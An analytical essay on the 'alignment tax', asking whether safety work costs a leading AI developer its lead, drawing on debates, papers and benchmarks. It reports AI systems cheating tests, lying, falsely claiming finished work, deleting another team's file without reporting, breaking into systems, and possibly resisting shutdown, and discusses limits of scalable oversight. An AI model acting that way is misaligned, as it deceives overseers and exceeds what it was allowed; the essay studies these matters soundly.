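Christiano described the assumption as one made for the sake of argument, and much of the discussion under his post concerns ways it could fail. One is that people may care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage but would not change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, answered that people could still lose much of the future's potential value through a one-time advantage. Both can be right, because people's share of the future could be stable but still too small.

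Dai's other objection is more serious for the one-time view. An aligned AI that follows its user's wishes will respect the user's mistakes, while an unaligned one can avoid those mistakes in its own plans and exploit them. People may also not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. If these problems lowered the return on people's resources year after year, they would be a growth penalty. Christiano replied that he had broader wishes in mind, such as making money while keeping the user in control of it, and that an AI could pursue these without leaving the strategy to the user. But he agreed that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised further objections to the assumption of equal growth.

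### No scalable solution is in hand

Nobody has yet found a solution that would make alignment a one-time tax. Leike, who is more hopeful than most, calls the alignment of superintelligence "an unsolved problem" in *Alignment is not solved*. Researchers still create training data and check results by reading and understanding what models produce, and he expects that to become impossible on many tasks. His team spent much of 2025 working on hard tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress.

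The events of 2025 are also consistent with safety being an ongoing problem. When developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, new failures appeared. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception. Developers brought most of this under control within months, but they had to do new safety work because their training methods had changed. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but argues that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, society may have to move to a stricter curve as AI becomes more powerful, so a developer could improve steadily on a fixed test and still fall further short of what safety requires.

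Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, holds a similar view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. In September 2026 he said that Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem (Ali, 2026). Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Greenblatt thinks political will and heavy investment in safety could lower the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. On that estimate, effort makes a large difference, and no single discovery will soon remove the need for it.

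Whether AI can do the work instead is still open. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building the next models. One reply to Leike, which its author also posted in the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, raises a problem with relying on models. Human scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or of a few similar ones, may all make the same subtle mistake. Research projects also involve small judgements throughout, too many for people to check them all.

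### A peak when the lead matters most

The tax could also peak at a bad time. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the rate of catastrophe rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the dangerous period to 1.20 a month at the end, even with the safety knowledge that a developer gains at full speed. The first rate means about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in a month, and the second would mean about 70% if it lasted a whole month. These figures come from assumptions, and Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, so the model can't be used to predict whether the tax will fall. But it illustrates why a leader might need most of its lead near the end. A developer that had already used its six months on earlier precautions would then have to choose between skipping safety work and letting a less careful rival go first.

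Safety work done early could make the peak smaller. In Gan's model, knowledge gained early is worth more because it reduces all the danger that follows. This assumes that lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, and the two sides disagree largely about whether they do. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may not be possible until AI has reached a certain level.

The leader would then have to do the remaining work quickly. Suppose that work would take 30 months at today's pace and the leader is six months ahead. If the leader stops capability research until the work is finished, AI must make safety research more than five times faster for the leader to keep any of its lead. With a threefold speed-up, the work would take ten months, and the rival would pass the leader after six.

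## The view that the cost recurs and accumulates

A leading developer that does new safety work on every model can stay ahead as long as the work stays affordable and no model leaves its successor weaker. Some researchers doubt that both conditions will hold. They expect each generation to be harder to align than the last, and a few think good values would put an AI at a disadvantage even if aligning it cost nothing.

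### When people can no longer check the work

RLHF depends on people being able to tell a better answer from a worse one. Developers can check their raters' judgements by paying a more expert person to rate the same answers. Leike pointed out in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this works only while there are better experts to hire. Developers also cannot always judge an AI agent's plan by its outcome, because carrying out the plan could harm someone. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", since models were not really superhuman yet.

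One proposed replacement is *scalable oversight*, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between the two sides and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points out of eleven. With a 400-point gap between the two sides, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in a debate game and between 9 and 14% in three other games. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

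Even if the debate figure held for a second gap of the same size, the chance of success across both gaps would be only about 27%. A developer that wanted better odds would have to check more or hold back the stronger model, and either would raise the tax by an unknown amount. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

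### Leike's condition

In Leike's example, a 1,000% tax raised the alignment work for a new model from 1% to 11% of its development budget. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he attached the condition that the performance tax must not rise much between generations. This condition matters because each model does the alignment work for the next.

If the tax stays at 1,000%, alignment takes 11% of every budget. If the tax doubles with each generation, the share rises to 21%, 41% and 81%, and aligning the fifth model would take 161% of its budget. With a new model every six months, the fifth model comes two years after the first. If the tax stays at 1,000% but the amount of work triples with each generation, the share also rises quickly, from 11% to 33% and then 99%.

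The effect on a lead depends on how fast compute is growing. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, a steady 11% share leaves the compute for everything else one month behind where it would have been. A 41% share leaves it 4.6 months behind, and an 81% share more than 14 months behind. A developer with a six-month lead could therefore sustain the 11% share indefinitely, but the 81% share would eliminate its lead.

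In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) give reasons to expect alignment work to grow. They describe a plan in which a team of people and AI agents works out how to align the next generation of agents, then estimates the probability that the new agent is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the new agent joins the team that assesses its own successor. Every generation therefore needs a new assessment.

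The assessments are also likely to get harder. More capable agents can design more elaborate experiments that are harder for people to evaluate. They also have more ways to misbehave, so there are more properties to test. Capability researchers can mostly train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely deploy a powerful AI to see whether it turns on them, so they have to judge how far to trust indirect evidence.

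People make those judgements badly, and training an AI on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some errors are still easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. If later errors are subtler, a developer might do too little safety work without knowing it. Its measured tax could then look steady while the tax needed to keep safety at a fixed level was rising.

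Leike replies, according to Transformer, that safeguards can evolve along with the models. Developers release many versions, each a modest step beyond the last, and can learn from mistakes along the way. That is a good reason to expect recurring alignment taxes to be small, but not to expect them to end, and it depends on the steps staying modest. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls the present situation roughly fine because the industry has learned to monitor failures and work on them, but he wants better alignment techniques before AI systems start building large parts of their successors on their own.

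### Safety that wears off

Even a safe model can become unsafe in later training. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models on their own answers. In each round, the researchers gave a model a prompt with a short cue, then trained it to respond the same way without the cue. The updated model served as the teacher for the next round.

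The prompts were 20 harmful requests, which the models at first refused or answered safely. One of the cues was the word "Excellent". One version of this training raised Phi-4 14B's compliance with harmful requests on a separate test from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3 14B's from 31% to 97%. Both models kept their performance on mathematics and instruction-following. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the problem was worse in the larger ones.

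The experiment is narrower than those figures suggest. Training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not have this effect, although the researchers could find particular harmless prompts that did. But the experiment shows that a developer can carry a model's abilities into the next round while losing its safety, and then has to start the safety work again.

Small losses could also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if a system became 1% less compliant with safety rules in each generation, it would be 40% less compliant after 50. The 1% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that nobody repairs the loss. A developer that repaired it in each generation would have a small recurring cost and no accumulated damage. But developers might skip the repair, because that saves money and nobody would notice a 1% change.

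*ReSI* (2026) describes a way to automate the repairs, in which AI systems look for weaknesses after each update and test fixes. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The best fix depends on the model and on the latest attacks, so the search has to run again for each version.

Nobody knows how long such fixes last. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) did not test whether its fixes for ten known failures survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The benchmarks also need revising for each model, because the old ones are too easy for more capable models.

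### Kokotajlo's puzzle

How much a recurring cost matters depends on what kind of contest the leader is in. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asks how an AI system compares with its rivals in three respects:

- *performance*, or how well it does the relevant tasks;
- *cost*, or how cheaply developers can build and run it;
- *date*, or how soon they can have it ready.

In one of his scenarios, an AI that reaches a certain level improves itself so fast that its owner can take control of the future. A project that gets there 100 days later loses, even if its system would be twice as capable at half the price. In another, billions of AI agents gradually take over the world economy over several decades. A 100-day delay hardly matters there, but a small lasting disadvantage in cost or performance could be decisive. He also imagines rival powers spending most of a decade in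 a largely cold conflict, where having the cleverest AI advisers matters more than having cheap ones.

Whether a safety method is competitive can therefore depend on the kind of contest. Kokotajlo gave two examples, which he called "mere hot takes". He guessed that training an AI to have human values would take a long time but reduce performance only slightly afterwards, which suits the slow economic scenario. Training AIs to imitate people and then scaling them up might be ready sooner but be less capable and more expensive.

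He drew up the categories to work out whether aligned AIs could hold out against unaligned ones. Many people worry that in a sufficiently competitive AI economy, efficient systems that devote nothing to art, philosophy or leisure would crowd out everything that people value for its own sake. Aligned AIs seem to face the same problem, because at least one rival will be willing to cut ethical corners and will gain an advantage by doing so.

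Kokotajlo answers that the advantage may be small, in which case it matters only under extremely intense competition on cost and performance. Eroding a lead also takes time. A long contest gives small differences more time to affect the outcome, but one that is too hurried leaves no time to align anything. He therefore hopes for something in between, where being early matters moderately.

Suppose a leader starts six months ahead and needs four months for alignment. If the contest ends at a capability level six months of work away, the leader can still win if its scruples slow its growth by up to 17%. If that level is five years away, the limit is 3%. If alignment takes eight months, the leader loses even if its scruples don't slow its growth at all. His answer therefore works if cutting corners gives an advantage of only a few per cent and alignment takes less time than the lead, but he offered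 no measurement of either.

### Taxes that come from the values themselves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same worry in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, asking whether goodness can compete. He distinguished the effort and resources needed to get an AI to pursue a goal from the disadvantages of pursuing a good one. Even if researchers could effortlessly give an AI any goal, an AI that refused to lie would still lose some contests to one that lied, so a technical solution to alignment would not remove this kind of alignment tax.

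Carlsmith accepts that human workers will not be able to compete with advanced AI. Human values could still survive, because workers can serve values other than their own, as when a parent hires a guard to protect a child. He asks whether highly capable AIs working for good values would be at a disadvantage against equally capable AIs working for something else.

His most worrying case is an AI that values only growth. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would need resources to make them, so it would have a reason to agree with others not to waste those resources. An AI that wanted only to expand would have no such reason, and might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody could bargain with it, because it would want nothing except faster expansion.

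The other cases are less exotic. An AI with good values may refuse to lie or steal even when that would help it win. It may have to protect humans, who are fragile and whom an enemy could threaten. It may also spend resources making sure its copies and successors keep the same values, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors value doesn't have to.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to stop growth-only systems from arising or from becoming powerful. This also frightens him, since whoever had such control could use it to impose tyranny or stagnation. He concedes that his argument is a little unfair, because he gets to choose what the rival is like. A real opponent with bad values might have scruples, or something fragile to protect. One commenter gave about an 80% chance that whoever reaches resources in space first could defend them with little effort,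 which would make a slightly faster rival much less dangerous.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the opposing case in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He argues that human kindness and fairness evolved under fierce competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another. An AI that kept its promises might likewise gain partners whose help could be worth more than the occasional successful lie. But this depends on the parties having roughly equal power, dealing with each other repeatedly and remembering who cheated. Millidge doubts that AIs will meet all these conditions. A latecomer that expects to win outright and never need its partners again would have much less reason to keep its promises.

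### The cost of deferring to people

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano discussed a cost that falls between the two kinds Carlsmith distinguished. Christiano wants AI to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that it helps people stay in control and correct its mistakes. Dai objected that such an AI would respect its user's mistakes, which led to an argument about what the AI would be trying to do.

Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described AIs that learn modest aims, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug without causing new ones. An AI like that might be safe, but it would hardly outmanoeuvre a superhuman strategist. Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" to mean both these aims and the much broader ones he relied on when he argued that the AI could compete.

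Christiano answered that the modest aims applied only to a stage of training. The AI that people used would learn from an even smarter one, and would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were worth having. It would act on what its user would want after careful reflection, and the user would normally want to stay in control. It would not need to copy a rival's moves, because it could find good strategies by the same method the rival used.

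Dai doubted that a corrigible AI could use the same method, because it leaves the long-term goal to its user, while an unaligned AI works backwards from a fixed one. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the opponent is getting the better position, but can do nothing about it except let another AI choose every move. Christiano thought that if users could see others gathering more useful resources, they would prefer their own AIs to gather the same ones.

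Dai also noticed that an AI acting on its user's reflective wishes might resist being switched off if it decided that the user would want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that people might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a precaution. I think this precaution creates the tax, because it makes the AI wait for what people actually say, when it could compete by acting on its own best judgement of what they want.

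Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people could stay involved once AI systems are rapidly building better ones, even if the systems tried to help them, because the process might be too fast or the decisions too complex. He compares involving them to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before its walk, but that doesn't help the family choose a country.

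### Which costs the next generation inherits

One test of whether a recurring cost compounds is whether the next model would still be weaker if the developer dropped the safety measure today. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to risks, recommending that each safety-relevant change be traced through later updates and into the systems that inherit its effects. Few developers publish enough to trace costs this way, so the classification below is based on how each cost works.

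| Recurring cost | Does the next generation inherit it? | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training that weakens a model sold to customers | No, if the developer trains the next model afresh | One-time loss |
| The same weakness in a model that does AI research | In part | Limited, unless the whole loss carries over |
| Alignment work at a steady share of a growing compute budget | Only up to a limit | One-time delay |
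| Alignment work at a rising share | Yes | Growing loss |
| Protecting people, at a fixed cost | Only up to a limit | One-time loss |
| Moral constraints that lower profits every year | Yes | Growth penalty |
| Checking that successors keep the same values | Yes, if it takes a steady share of growth | Growth penalty |
| Refusing to burn resources for speed | Yes | Growth penalty |
| Stopping work to wait for human judgement | Yes | Growth penalty that rises as AI speeds up |

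Even if people always need protection, the burden shrinks relative to the AI economy, because their needs do not double whenever the economy does. If protection at first takes 5% of the resources that would otherwise go into growth, it takes about 2.5% after one doubling and 1.25% after two. The total delay is the same as from losing 5% of resources once, or about 7% of one doubling time. The greater danger is that a rival could threaten people with an engineered plague, which might decide the contest whatever the growth rates were. Christiano listed this danger among the ways his assumption could fail.

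Moral constraints can cause either a one-time or a compounding loss. A leader that refuses to steal a rival's model gives up a single gain. But if it refuses to deceive its customers while its rival profits from deceiving them, it has less to reinvest every year, and each year's shortfall reduces what it can earn in the next.

The costs in several of Carlsmith's cases do compound, though perhaps too slowly to matter to a company. If checking successors for changed values took 2% of a leader's growth, a six-month lead would last 25 years. Carlsmith was discussing the very long run, in which even 2% is eventually fatal. An AI that burns galaxies for speed is a problem in that future, but it hardly affects which developer is ahead next year.

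Waiting for people is different, because AI can speed up the rest of the work while human judgement stays slow. Suppose the leader is one model ahead of its rival, each model takes six months to build, and all work stops for two weeks while people review the result. The rival catches up after six and a half years. If AI later cuts the building time to one month and the review still takes two weeks, the rival catches up in three months. The leader could avoid most of this delay by continuing research with the existing model during the review, but only while people can still complete a meaningful review in two weeks.

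## The view that alignment makes systems more capable

Waiting for human judgement, protecting people and refusing to deceive customers all put a developer at some disadvantage. AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment research team, argued in 2024 that some alignment work gives a developer an advantage instead. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes techniques that make a model both safer and more capable, and urges researchers to look for more of them. If a cautious leader could rely on such techniques, its safety work might lengthen its lead.

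AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some chance of advancing capabilities. Both statements were so strongly worded that even someone quite worried about alignment work advancing capabilities might have rejected them. But the respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than they were.

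### RLHF, reasoning steps and other minds

AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which makes a model's answers less toxic and dangerous and makes the model much better at doing what users ask. All the leading developers adopted it to some degree, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because they could not compete without it. GPT-4 was both far more useful and far better aligned than its base model. In 2022, Anthropic reported a similar gain for its large models, though its small ones lost ability.

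The second example is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, not just its final answer. When only the final answer is rewarded, a model that reaches the right answer through a mistake still gets full marks. Rewarding each step teaches the model to avoid such mistakes and makes its reasoning easier for people to follow. AE Studio cited OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence that this improves both capability and safety, since o1 did four times better on a hard test of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. But OpenAI's public documentation did not say whether it had trained o1 this way, so o1 is weaker evidence than AE Studio suggested.

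AE Studio was most excited about social abilities, such as working out what other people know and want. It hopes to build AI systems whose goals include the goals of the people they affect. Such a system might cooperate better, and it would have a reason not to harm anyone. The capability gain is plausible, but the safety gain depends on the system caring about people as well as understanding them, because knowing what people want also makes it easier to deceive them.

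### Newer evidence

In February 2025, AE Studio listed ten more examples in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. In one, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions to mathematics problems instead of imitating right ones. After about an hour of training on 50,000 examples, these models matched others trained on far more data. In another, a small add-on model called Aligner corrected a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, harmless and honest without changing the larger model.

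Not all ten are examples of a negative tax. One method averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which preserves more of its original ability but only reduces a positive tax. Another has a model generate and recombine many answers to a planning problem, which has no obvious connection to safety.

AE Studio compares alignment to solar power, which cost $100 a watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, thanks to sustained investment. Early alignment work might likewise be expensive but eventually bring in more than it cost. AE Studio concedes that not every technique will, and that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems. Making models more capable can also give them new ways to get around oversight.

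Some newer techniques have almost no alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* describes adding synthetic text to a model's pretraining data to improve its later behaviour. This needed no new algorithms and had only a marginal effect on general capability, which the team hopes to remove with minor changes.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared benchmark scores for 63 base models from 16 families to examine whether reasoning and truthfulness conflict. In most families, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved among the smaller models, but both improved among the larger ones. The size at which this changed varied about sixtyfold between families. Two families trained on carefully selected data, Phi and Qwen3, showed no conflict at any size, and Amin concludes that the alignment tax is a design choice.

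Amin's results suggest that developers can avoid one kind of conflict, but they are correlations between models, not a test of an alignment technique. He also could not separate the effect of better data from other changes between generations of Qwen. And a model can do well on a truthfulness quiz and still be unsafe in other ways.

### Alignment windfalls

An alignment technique can also pay for itself without raising capability. An *alignment windfall* is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to increase its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. For example, Elicit, an AI research assistant, breaks research tasks into small steps that are easier to check. Its users stake their reputations on the results, so they are paying partly for the checks that make the system easier to supervise.

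Governments and customers can turn a tax into a windfall. If a law requires every developer to test its models, law-abiding rivals can no longer gain an advantage by skipping the tests. Volvo spent decades advertising the safety of its cars, and an AI company could do the same if enough customers cared. A good safety record may also help with hiring. But companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about, so researchers who find and publicise new ones may change what companies do.

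A windfall helps the leader in a race only if the leader can turn the money into faster progress. Suppose the money buys 10% more research compute, in a field where compute doubles every six months. The leader's compute is then about 0.8 months ahead of where it would have been. Under Gan's equation for research speed, the gain in capability also levels off at about 0.8 months.

### Cheating by AI agents

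Reliability is perhaps the safety property that customers most obviously want. An AI agent cheats, or *reward hacks*, when it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Someone who pays for working software does not want an agent that rewrites the tests so broken software passes. Safety researchers also worry about cheating because, in experiments at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat in training also began to deceive and sabotage, as The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports.

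Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range of results.

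| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. That would be surprising if making models honest greatly reduced their capability. But it does not show that honesty made the models more capable, because the two companies can afford to spend heavily on both. The cheating rates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

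A benchmark can make honesty look like an alignment tax even when it doesn't make a model less capable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of a set of cybersecurity tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If a developer stopped a model with average results from cheating, and the model solved no extra tasks honestly, its score would drop by about 15 percentage points even though it would be just as good at the real work.

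Even a developer that cares only about capability will probably have to deal with models that cheat. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, suggest that the main cause is reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes. A model trained this way can score well on any task by working out what the grader wants. Developers also use this kind of training to make models more capable, so an unrestrained latecomer will have the same problem, and its customers will want it fixed. The leader's work on reliability therefore may not put it at a disadvantage.

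Some alignment fixes take little work. When Anthropic told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, the worst of its misbehaviour beyond cheating almost disappeared. Anthropic now uses this method, called *inoculation prompting*, to train Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. The method is meant to keep cheating from leading to worse behaviour, not to stop the cheating itself.

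However, customers pressure developers only over failures they notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents, about a fifth of them significant or severe, though nobody has verified them. Other failures appear only in unusual conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, and 94% of them cheated after they saw a teammate get away with it. A company could therefore choose a model because it rarely cheats alone and still end up with a team of agents that cheats.

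Developers can miss serious failures too. In September 2026, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Looking for such rare failures costs money, and customers may never notice whether a developer has done it.

### Objections to the negative tax

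One reader of AE Studio's 2024 post doubted that RLHF has a negative tax, because the fair comparison, as with InstructGPT, is with a model trained only to be helpful. Such a model would probably be at least as capable. Similarly, an agent needs slightly more time to check whether its plan is ethical as well as whether it will work.

AE Studio replied that some techniques work partly by making the model more capable, and that RLHF did far more to GPT-4 than teach it to refuse requests. Both points are true, but a rival that rewarded only helpfulness would get those gains too. The rival might not be able to sell such a model. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful, found it totally amoral, and it once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. But the rival would only have to make the model it sells harmless enough to avoid a scandal,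 and it could still use the unrestricted version for its own research.

Another reader pointed out that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while safe AI remains much harder to build than dangerous AI. Suppose a dangerous system would take 30 months to build and a safe one 40. If a new alignment technique saves three months on both, it has a negative tax in AE Studio's sense, but the dangerous system can still arrive ten months earlier. AE Studio accepted the distinction but answered that a powerful enough technique could make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI, and it hopes researchers will find one.

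Alignment work that makes a model more capable can still slow a developer down if the same money would have produced a larger gain elsewhere. For example, a developer might spend $100 million on alignment and make its model 5% more capable, when ordinary research would have made it 8% more capable for the same price. If capability doubles every four months, the developer is then about 0.16 months behind where it could have been. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. In those cases, however, a rival that cares only about capability would also have reason to use them.

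### What happens when the rival copies it

Suppose an alignment technique gives the leader's models a one-time 10% gain in capability. If capability doubles every four months, this adds about 0.55 months to a six-month lead. When the rival adopts the same technique, its models gain 10% too, and the lead returns to six months.

Now suppose the leader also uses a safety measure that lowers capability by 10% and that the rival does not copy. Together, the technique that raises capability and the safety measure leave the leader's models only 1% less capable than they would have been with neither, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. A developer that tested only its own models would report a tax of 1%. But once the rival has copied the technique, the lead is 5.4 months, the same as if the technique had never existed.

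The effect is less obvious when a technique speeds up growth. If it raises the leader's growth rate by a share φ and the rival copies it after *k* months, the leader has by then gained φ*k* months of work at the old pace. The rival then also works 1 + φ times as fast, so the lead becomes

(*T* + φ*k*)/(1 + φ) months.

If a developer starts six months ahead and its capabilities grow 10% faster than its rival's, its lead reaches 7.2 months after a year, then falls to 6.5 when the rival copies the technique. If the rival copies it after only two months, the lead falls to 5.6 months, shorter than at the start. The leader's advantage in capability has grown slightly, but the lead in months is shorter because the rival can now close any gap faster. In general, the lead ends up longer only if the rival takes more than *T* months to copy the technique.

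Most leaders will also have some safety measures that slow development more than they speed it up. The next table adds a permanent 10% growth penalty for the leader alone.

| When the rival copies the growth technique | Rival draws level |
|---|---|
| At once | Month 55 |
| After 6 months | Month 60 |
| After 12 months | Month 65 |
| After 24 months | Month 76 |
| Never | Month 600 |

Without the technique, the rival would catch up in month 60, so a year of exclusive use keeps the leader ahead for only about five more months. The 10% penalty, which the rival doesn't share, determines the long-run result.

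Competitors may copy an alignment technique quickly. Researchers published most of AE Studio's examples, and developers across the industry soon adopted RLHF. But a company that finds a profitable technique has a reason to keep it secret, and developers already withhold many details of how they train their models.

Developers are less likely to recover the cost of safeguards against misuse. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The rate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A customer who wants help with their accounts gains nothing when the model refuses to help someone else make a weapon, so a latecomer has little commercial reason to match the lower rate unless the law requires it or the company fears a scandal. It also has little commercial reason to check its models for hidden goals that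 no customer has noticed, or to wait two months before using a new model for research.

AE Studio's best imaginable case is a technique that removes the existential risk from AI and improves capability so much that every developer has to use it. The latecomer would then copy the safety along with the capability, and it would matter much less who was ahead. If a technique has a negative tax but falls short of that, a leader that finds it must choose between keeping it secret to protect its lead and publishing it in the hope of making its rival's models safer. If the leader publishes it, the rival may copy only the part that makes its models more capable.

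## How large the measured taxes are

Safeguards use up a leader's lead when rivals have no commercial reason to copy them. Researchers have measured the alignment tax of some of these safeguards, mostly on open-weight models much weaker than the best ones. In the worst case, safety training halved a model's score on reasoning tests, while in the best cases the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

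### Before and after safety training

The usual experiment gives a model a set of tests, trains it to be safer, then gives it the same tests again. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* writes the result as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on the general tests.

A seven-point loss on a test doesn't directly show how large the tax is. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike converts such losses into the extra inference compute needed to make up for them. If a model always needs the better of two answers to make up the loss, the tax is 100%. This conversion works only for failures that another attempt can fix. A model that refuses a harmless request, for example, will often keep refusing it.

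The best-known early losses were in InstructGPT in 2022. Later work on RLHF found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging the models from before and after RLHF was the most effective remedy, though a slight loss remained.

### Large losses in reasoning models

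Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have shown the largest losses. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied one called s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers made it by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions to hard problems. That training raised average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers to a set of harmful questions from 16.7% to 60.4%.

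Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples, using two sets. Each example in the first set had a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model had learned to reason. The second set, called SafeChain, had long reasoning before each safe answer. Accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

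SafeChain lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point for each point by which it reduced harmful answers. The stricter training, with short refusals, reduced harmful answers by another 30 points, but lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points for each of them. These are two different methods, not two settings of one method, so they don't show how accuracy generally changes with safety. But they do show why a tax figure means little without the level of safety reached.

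The results also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only one percentage point, or two questions out of 198. But the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect the GPQA loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what the model already wrote. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on GPQA and became very slightly more harmful.

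The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the development tax was close to zero, but the performance tax was very large. A serious developer would spend more on the training to preserve more of the model's ability. DeepSeek, for example, says it tried to improve R1's reasoning in the same training stage that made the model more helpful and harmless. The experiment is better evidence of how much ability careless safety training can remove than of how much a careful leader has to give up.

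### Training that avoids the conflict

Later methods are designed to stop safety training from damaging other abilities. At each step of training, the developer calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. If the gradient for safety points partly against the gradient for reasoning, a step that improves safety also makes reasoning worse.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together and remove the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning. If *s* is the safety gradient and *r* the reasoning gradient, they replace *s* with

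*s* − [min(0, *s*·*r*) / ‖*r*‖²] *r*.

The formula leaves *s* unchanged when the two gradients agree (*s*·*r* is positive), and when they conflict it removes just enough of *s* to leave it at right angles to *r*. For very small steps, the safety training then does not harm reasoning. Real steps are larger, so some loss is still possible, and the protection covers only abilities that the reasoning problems represent.

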